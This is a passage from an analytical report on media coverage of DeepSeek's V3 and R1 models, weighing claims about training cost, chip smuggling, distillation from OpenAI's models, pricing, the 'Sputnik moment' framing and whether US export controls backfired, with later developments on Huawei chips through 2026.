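Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defense company Anduril, rejected the figure. "The $5M number is bogus", he wrote in a post that Browne and Butts quoted. He accused a Chinese hedge fund of promoting the number to discourage investment in American startups, profit from bets against Nvidia and hide sanctions evasion, but he offered no calculation or document. The accusation also fits poorly with DeepSeek's technical report, which listed what the figure excluded and gave enough detail for outsiders to check the arithmetic.

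Seena Rejal of NetMind, a London startup, told CNBC that there was no reason to disbelieve DeepSeek, and that V3 would be very efficient even if the cost figure were "off by a certain factor". NetMind sold access to DeepSeek's models, so Rejal was not neutral, but the arithmetic supports this view better than Luckey's. Browne and Butts reported both opinions but gave readers no way to choose between them.

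Alexandr Wang's objection was about the chips. "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s", he told CNBC, adding that the company couldn't discuss them because of the export controls. Wang offered no evidence, and neither did Elon Musk, who replied "Obviously" to a clip of the interview, McKenna reported.

SemiAnalysis's estimate only partly supports Wang. Patel and colleagues warned that 50,000 Hopper GPUs are "not the same as 50,000 H100". They thought DeepSeek had about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s, with many more H20s on order, which Nvidia could still sell in China at the time.

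Even if DeepSeek owned H100s, as Wang claimed, the cost figure would change little. DeepSeek might not have used them for V3. If it secretly did, it would have saved time mainly on communication between chips, because the H100 calculates no faster than the H800, and the computing bill would have been similar. DeepSeek's account of its hardware would be false, however, which matters a great deal for export controls.

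Nvidia responded that the GPUs DeepSeek used were fully export-compliant. This supports DeepSeek's account of V3, since H800s were legal when it bought them. But Nvidia had a commercial interest in saying so, and its statement, as CNBC reported it, covers only the chips DeepSeek used, not others it may have owned. By February, American authorities were investigating whether DeepSeek had got around export rules by buying chips through Singapore, according to Sun and Mackenzie.

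DeepSeek's later papers are consistent with its original account. Zhao and colleagues described a network designed to connect up to 16,384 GPUs, and wrote that "policy and regulatory constraints" had kept it to just over 2,000. The Nature supplement lists 512 H800s for R1 and A100s for the preparatory work. Their detail would be awkward to invent, but the papers come from the company under suspicion and can't rule out other chips elsewhere.

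SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance* describes how Huawei demonstrated in 2026 that its Ascend chips could run DeepSeek's V4 model from the day of its release. This doesn't establish which chips DeepSeek used to train V4, let alone V3, because running a finished model is different from training one.

### Did DeepSeek learn from OpenAI's models?

OpenAI told CNBC it was reviewing the distillation allegation, which is about where V3's and R1's abilities came from. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, wrote that R1 made the same mistakes as o1 and took this as a strong sign of copying, but he gave no examples. Hassabis told Bloomberg that DeepSeek seemed to have relied on some Western models, but he gave no specifics either.

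If this is true, the number of GPU hours stays the same, but DeepSeek would have benefited from work that OpenAI had paid for. A developer without access to such output might need to spend more to match V3.

DeepSeek answered in the Nature supplement that it had trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no deliberately added synthetic data (text written by AI). It acknowledged that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly. This is plausible, since people post chatbot answers all over the web. But the statement covers only the base model, so it doesn't establish where all the example answers in V3's post-training came from.

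R1's published method is some evidence against direct copying. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) described how R1-Zero attempted problems, was rewarded for correct final answers, and gradually produced longer and better reasoning. They gave it no worked solutions to imitate. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 math competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A model could learn this way without seeing o1's output. Still, Guo and colleagues thought the reasoning examples in V3's web data had helped, and some of those may have come from OpenAI's models.

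### Training cost and the price to users

At the January 2025 prices that Browne and Butts compared, a 1,000-token question with 10,000 tokens of reasoning and answer cost about 2 cents with R1 and 62 cents with o1. A cheap training run doesn't by itself make answers cheap, because DeepSeek pays for the run once but pays for chips and electricity every time somebody asks a question.

V3's design does reduce the cost of each answer. Using 37 billion parameters per token saves computing when the model answers, as well as during training. V3 also stores its record of a conversation in about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B.

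But Epoch AI thought the price gap with o1 came mostly from OpenAI's large profit margin, and Patel and colleagues believed DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers. They also pointed out that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model released the month before R1, was even cheaper than R1. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a smaller model without o1's reasoning ability, was also cheaper, at 15 cents per million input tokens against R1's 55 cents.

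In *DeepSeek Debrief*, published in July 2025, Zhou, Kourabi and Patel (2025) linked R1's low price to the fear that DeepSeek would turn AI models into a cheap commodity. That fear mainly concerned the profits of companies that sell access to models, such as OpenAI. The worry about demand for Nvidia's chips rested more on the training cost, so a reader who confused R1's price with its training cost could easily have confused the two threats as well.

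## What did the coverage say about US leadership and export controls?

R1 matched an OpenAI model first released four months earlier, so it narrowed the American lead without ending it. CNBC also reported the argument that US export controls had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to become more efficient. The controls probably pushed DeepSeek towards efficiency, but there is little evidence that they left China better off than it would have been with more chips.

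### The "Sputnik moment"

On Sunday 26 January 2025, the day before the crash, the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" in a social media post (Hetzner, 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'*). The Soviet launch of Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957 caused panic in the United States because it suggested that Soviet space technology was ahead. According to RUSI, President Eisenhower argued in 1958 that a lasting gap would threaten American leadership and security, and the US established NASA soon afterwards.

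No surviving item credited to Kharpal contains Andreessen's phrase. Little of his live television work survives, so he may have mentioned it on air, but there are no grounds for attributing the comparison to him.

Fareed Zakaria, an American journalist, thought R1 was in some ways a bigger event than Sputnik. In *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, he pointed out that few people in 1957 thought the Soviet economy was more advanced than America's, whereas DeepSeek was a private company. Sheehan told the Carnegie Endowment that DeepSeek had finished an initial version of R1 a couple of months after OpenAI released o1, and that Chinese companies had taken far longer to catch up in earlier years. In CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, Yasir Atalan counted three other Chinese labs that announced models around the same time and claimed the models could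 match o1 on important tests.

Unlike Sputnik, however, R1 was not the first of its kind, because OpenAI had already released o1. OpenAI was also preparing o1's successor, o3, which early reports described as far better. "It's not a leap forward on AI frontier capabilities", Lennart Heim, an AI researcher at the think tank RAND, told TIME. Atalan added that the Soviet Union had built Sputnik largely without American help, while DeepSeek depended on American chips and drew on American research.

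Huw Roberts, who wrote the RUSI commentary, described two ways China could overtake the United States. Chinese companies might build cheap AI into factories, cities and offices faster than American ones, and slowly become more productive. Or Chinese researchers might succeed with a different approach to AI, such as systems modeled more closely on the brain, while American companies kept spending on ever larger models. R1 was not an example of either. The comparison with 1957 describes the alarm in Washington fairly well, including President Trump's remark that DeepSeek should be "a wake-up call", but it gives the wrong idea of who was ahead.

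### Hassabis and LeCun on DeepSeek's achievement

CNBC's report from Paris on 9 February included a more measured opinion from Demis Hassabis, the Google DeepMind chief. In NBC Miami's copy of the report, he called DeepSeek's model "probably the best work I've seen come out of China", praised the company's "extremely good engineering" and said the model "changes things on a geopolitical scale". But he said there was "no actual new scientific advance", because DeepSeek had used known techniques.

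These statements are compatible. A company can change the balance between two countries by doing something others already know how to do, if people had assumed the company couldn't do it. Roberts also thought Western companies already knew and had experimented with many of DeepSeek's techniques.

Still, Hassabis was a competitor, and his phrase "no actual new scientific advance" is a little harsh. DeepSeek published the method behind R1, which OpenAI had not done for o1, so other researchers learned something from it even if OpenAI and Google did not.

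Hassabis also promoted Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash models, released to everyone that week, as more efficient than DeepSeek's. CNBC later added a correction about this comparison, but the corrected article includes no measurements, so readers had to rely on a competitor's claim.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected to framing the event as a national contest. ITPro's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek has Silicon Valley flustered* quoted a post in which he wrote that people who concluded that China was surpassing the US were misreading it, and that the correct reading was that "open source models are surpassing proprietary ones". He added that DeepSeek had built on other people's published work, including Meta's Llama models, and that everyone could now build on DeepSeek's.

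LeCun was right that American developers could use R1 too, unlike a Soviet satellite. But he had an interest in this interpretation because Meta gave its own models away. "Surpassing" was also too strong for a model that roughly tied with o1. His interpretation doesn't rule out the national one either, since DeepSeek was both open and Chinese.

### Did the export controls backfire?

After the crash, Jeff Cox reported for CNBC that analysts saw DeepSeek's advance as an unintended consequence of US trade policy. The article, which The Nightly republished as *How US efforts to restrict China from Nvidia's fastest chips may have backfired*, relies on opinions from people in finance. Sandeep Deshpande of JPMorgan wrote that investors worried the restrictions had "engendered innovation" in China. David Bahnsen, an investment manager, thought the restrictions had "very likely incentivised China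 to develop on their own". Neither offered evidence about how DeepSeek built its models.

Cox also seems to have misunderstood the hardware. He wrote that China had responded to the controls with its own, cheaper chips, and that these "came to fruition with DeepSeek". But DeepSeek said it trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia designed. This mistake makes DeepSeek look like proof that China no longer needed American chips.

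Other writers made a better version of the argument, based on software. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, wrote in the Financial Times that China's efficiency gains were "no accident" but a direct response to the restrictions, as Kahn (2025) reported in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) likewise argued that the controls might be accelerating China's progress. Sheehan partly agreed, calling DeepSeek's efficiency a likely "knock-on effect" of the controls.

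V3's design supports Sheehan's view. DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to get around the H800's slow links, and would have had less reason to do so with H100s. But some of their other methods, such as 8-bit arithmetic, save money on any suitable chip, so a company with no shortage of chips would want them too.

Nvidia may also have helped DeepSeek. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican head of the House China committee, wrote that Nvidia's technical support had improved DeepSeek's use of H800 chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to 'Co-Design' DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). If so, scarcity and Chinese ingenuity explain only part of DeepSeek's efficiency.

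Even if the controls caused most of the efficiency gains, they backfired only if China gained more from efficiency than it lost in chips. Suppose the controls leave a lab with a quarter of the chips it would otherwise have bought, and the shortage leads its engineers to get twice as much work out of each one. The lab still has half the computing power it would have had, and would need to become four times as efficient to break even. If it then publishes its methods, as DeepSeek did, American labs can apply them to their larger stocks of chips.

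Gulf News' *DeepSeek's AI model tests limits of US restrictions on Nvidia chips* reprinted a 2024 complaint from Liang, DeepSeek's founder: "Bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." He had reason to want the bans lifted, but the complaint is plausible. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, told a podcast that more computing power helps even an efficient lab, because the lab can run more experiments and have a model try a problem more times. Kahn found this convincing and thought the restrictions probably still made sense.

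### The case that the controls needed more time

Sam Winter-Levy, who spoke to the Carnegie Endowment alongside Sheehan, pointed out that DeepSeek had bought most of its training chips while sales to China were still legal. In his view, the controls only began to have a real effect in October 2023, when the US stopped allowing H800 sales. American companies were also just starting to install Nvidia's next generation of chips, which China could not buy, so he thought the American lead might grow again.

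According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), the Commerce Department realized a month after issuing its first rules that it had left that gap, but didn't ban the H800 until October 2023. With a faster ban, DeepSeek would have had to use H20s, whose computing performance is 6.7 times worse than the H100's. V3's pretraining took about 54 days on roughly 2,000 H800s, so the same number of H20s might have needed about a year. This is a rough upper estimate, because the H20 has faster links than the H800 and would have lost less time on communication between chips.

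Fox Business' *US reportedly investigating whether China's DeepSeek used restricted AI chips* reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought some of DeepSeek's chips "seem very likely to have been smuggled", while others had arrived before a ban or had never been banned. Amodei runs a competitor and wanted stricter controls. Alexandr Wang had made a similar allegation on CNBC, and neither man gave evidence.

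Heim argued that companies still need chips after training, to serve their users. If AI agents eventually do people's jobs, he told TIME, the number of "digital workers" available will depend on the supply of computing power. A country with less computing power could therefore match the best American model and still get much less economic or military benefit from its own. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment added that China would probably have made more breakthroughs with more computing power, so DeepSeek's success didn't prove that the controls had no effect.

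The problem with this defense is that no evidence could count against the controls if every Chinese success only means that they need more time. Winter-Levy partly avoided this problem by conceding that DeepSeek had weakened the most optimistic theory, that the controls would stop China from training any highly capable model. He defended the more modest aim of slowing the spread of powerful AI through China's economy and military.

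Different evidence would support each view:

| Evidence | If the controls failed | If they had not yet taken effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chips used to train newer Chinese models | Plenty of smuggled Nvidia chips, or Chinese chips that do the job about as well | Old stock and weaker chips, with delays |
| Service to users | Chinese companies can serve as many customers as they attract | Chinese companies run short of computing |
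| Total computing power | China keeps pace | The American lead grows as old chips wear out |
| Best models | The gap closes and stays closed | The gap grows as American labs use newer chips |

Comparing the best American and Chinese models is the least reliable of these tests, because Chinese labs can stay close behind with far fewer chips by learning from published research or training on the output of American models. Evidence of large-scale smuggling would also need careful interpretation, since it would show that the US had enforced the rules badly, but not that a shortage of chips is harmless.

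### Chinese chips since 2025

The evidence on training mostly favors the view that the controls took time. SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek's attempt to use Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next major model. Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that by June 2026 Huawei's chips could do some of this work and had been used to refine a DeepSeek model. But Feng wrote that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training, which is much harder than running a finished model.

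Software is part of the difficulty. Epoch AI described the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, and expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years. Liang told investors that training on more Chinese chips was a major priority for DeepSeek, and that Huawei might start delivering suitable ones as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. The plan is meant to reduce the company's dependence on Nvidia, which some commentators thought R1 had ended almost two years earlier.

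China has made more progress in running models. In December 2026 DeepSeek released the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, and said these chips already handled substantial traffic. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), requests over a two-hour period averaged about 98,000 tokens of input. Half began to receive an answer within 277 milliseconds, and the text then arrived at about 138 tokens per second.

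This is a fast commercial service and a clear advance on what SemiAnalysis had described, when Western hardware still handled most of DeepSeek's tokens. The speeds somewhat overstate the chips' performance, because DeepSeek had already processed and stored most of the input. DeepSeek also didn't disclose how many chips it needed or what share of its total traffic they handled. The same code also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

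Huawei's larger problem is quantity. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to keep their processors supplied with data, and Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplied together, these figures give Nvidia about 200 times Huawei's total computing power in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. On this forecast, Huawei would halve the gap in two years but still produce only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia.

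China can also use foreign chips, so its total supply depends heavily on American policy. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exports of three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. The council favors keeping the controls, but its calculation illustrates why an improvement in Chinese models after the US loosens the rules wouldn't show that the original rules had failed.

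### Kharpal's 2026 interview and the gap between models

Kharpal's clearest later contribution on DeepSeek and chips is a January 2026 interview with Hassabis, which he and his CNBC colleague Steve Kovach recorded in London for the first episode of *The Tech Download*. According to the summary in Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026), Hassabis thought Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones. But he said Chinese labs had not yet shown they could invent something fundamentally new, which he considered far harder than copying.

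Hassabis also doubted that export controls were China's main handicap, because DeepSeek had come close to the leading models without the best Nvidia chips. He thought research culture mattered more. This was his opinion, not Kharpal's, and it conflicts with Liang's complaint about chip bans. Liang knew DeepSeek's constraints at first hand, while Hassabis runs a competing lab whose strength is original research. They may also have been talking about different things, since a lack of chips can slow a lab down without explaining why it hasn't invented a new kind of model.

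At Davos the same month, Hassabis called the response to DeepSeek a "massive overreaction", according to Insurance Journal. Tufts University reached a similar conclusion a year after R1, finding American companies still ahead in chips, model quality and sales. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Heim expected China to match American models during 2025 while the US kept a large lead in total computing power. Chinese models fell slightly short of that forecast, but the US did keep its large lead in computing power.

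In December 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, but they remain some months behind the leading American models, which are closed, so LeCun's prediction has not come true for the most capable models. The lag is about the same as the four months between o1 and R1. The strongest supporters of export controls had hoped that tighter chip supply would stop Chinese labs from competing. After nearly two years those labs are still competing, though greater efficiency has not put them ahead.
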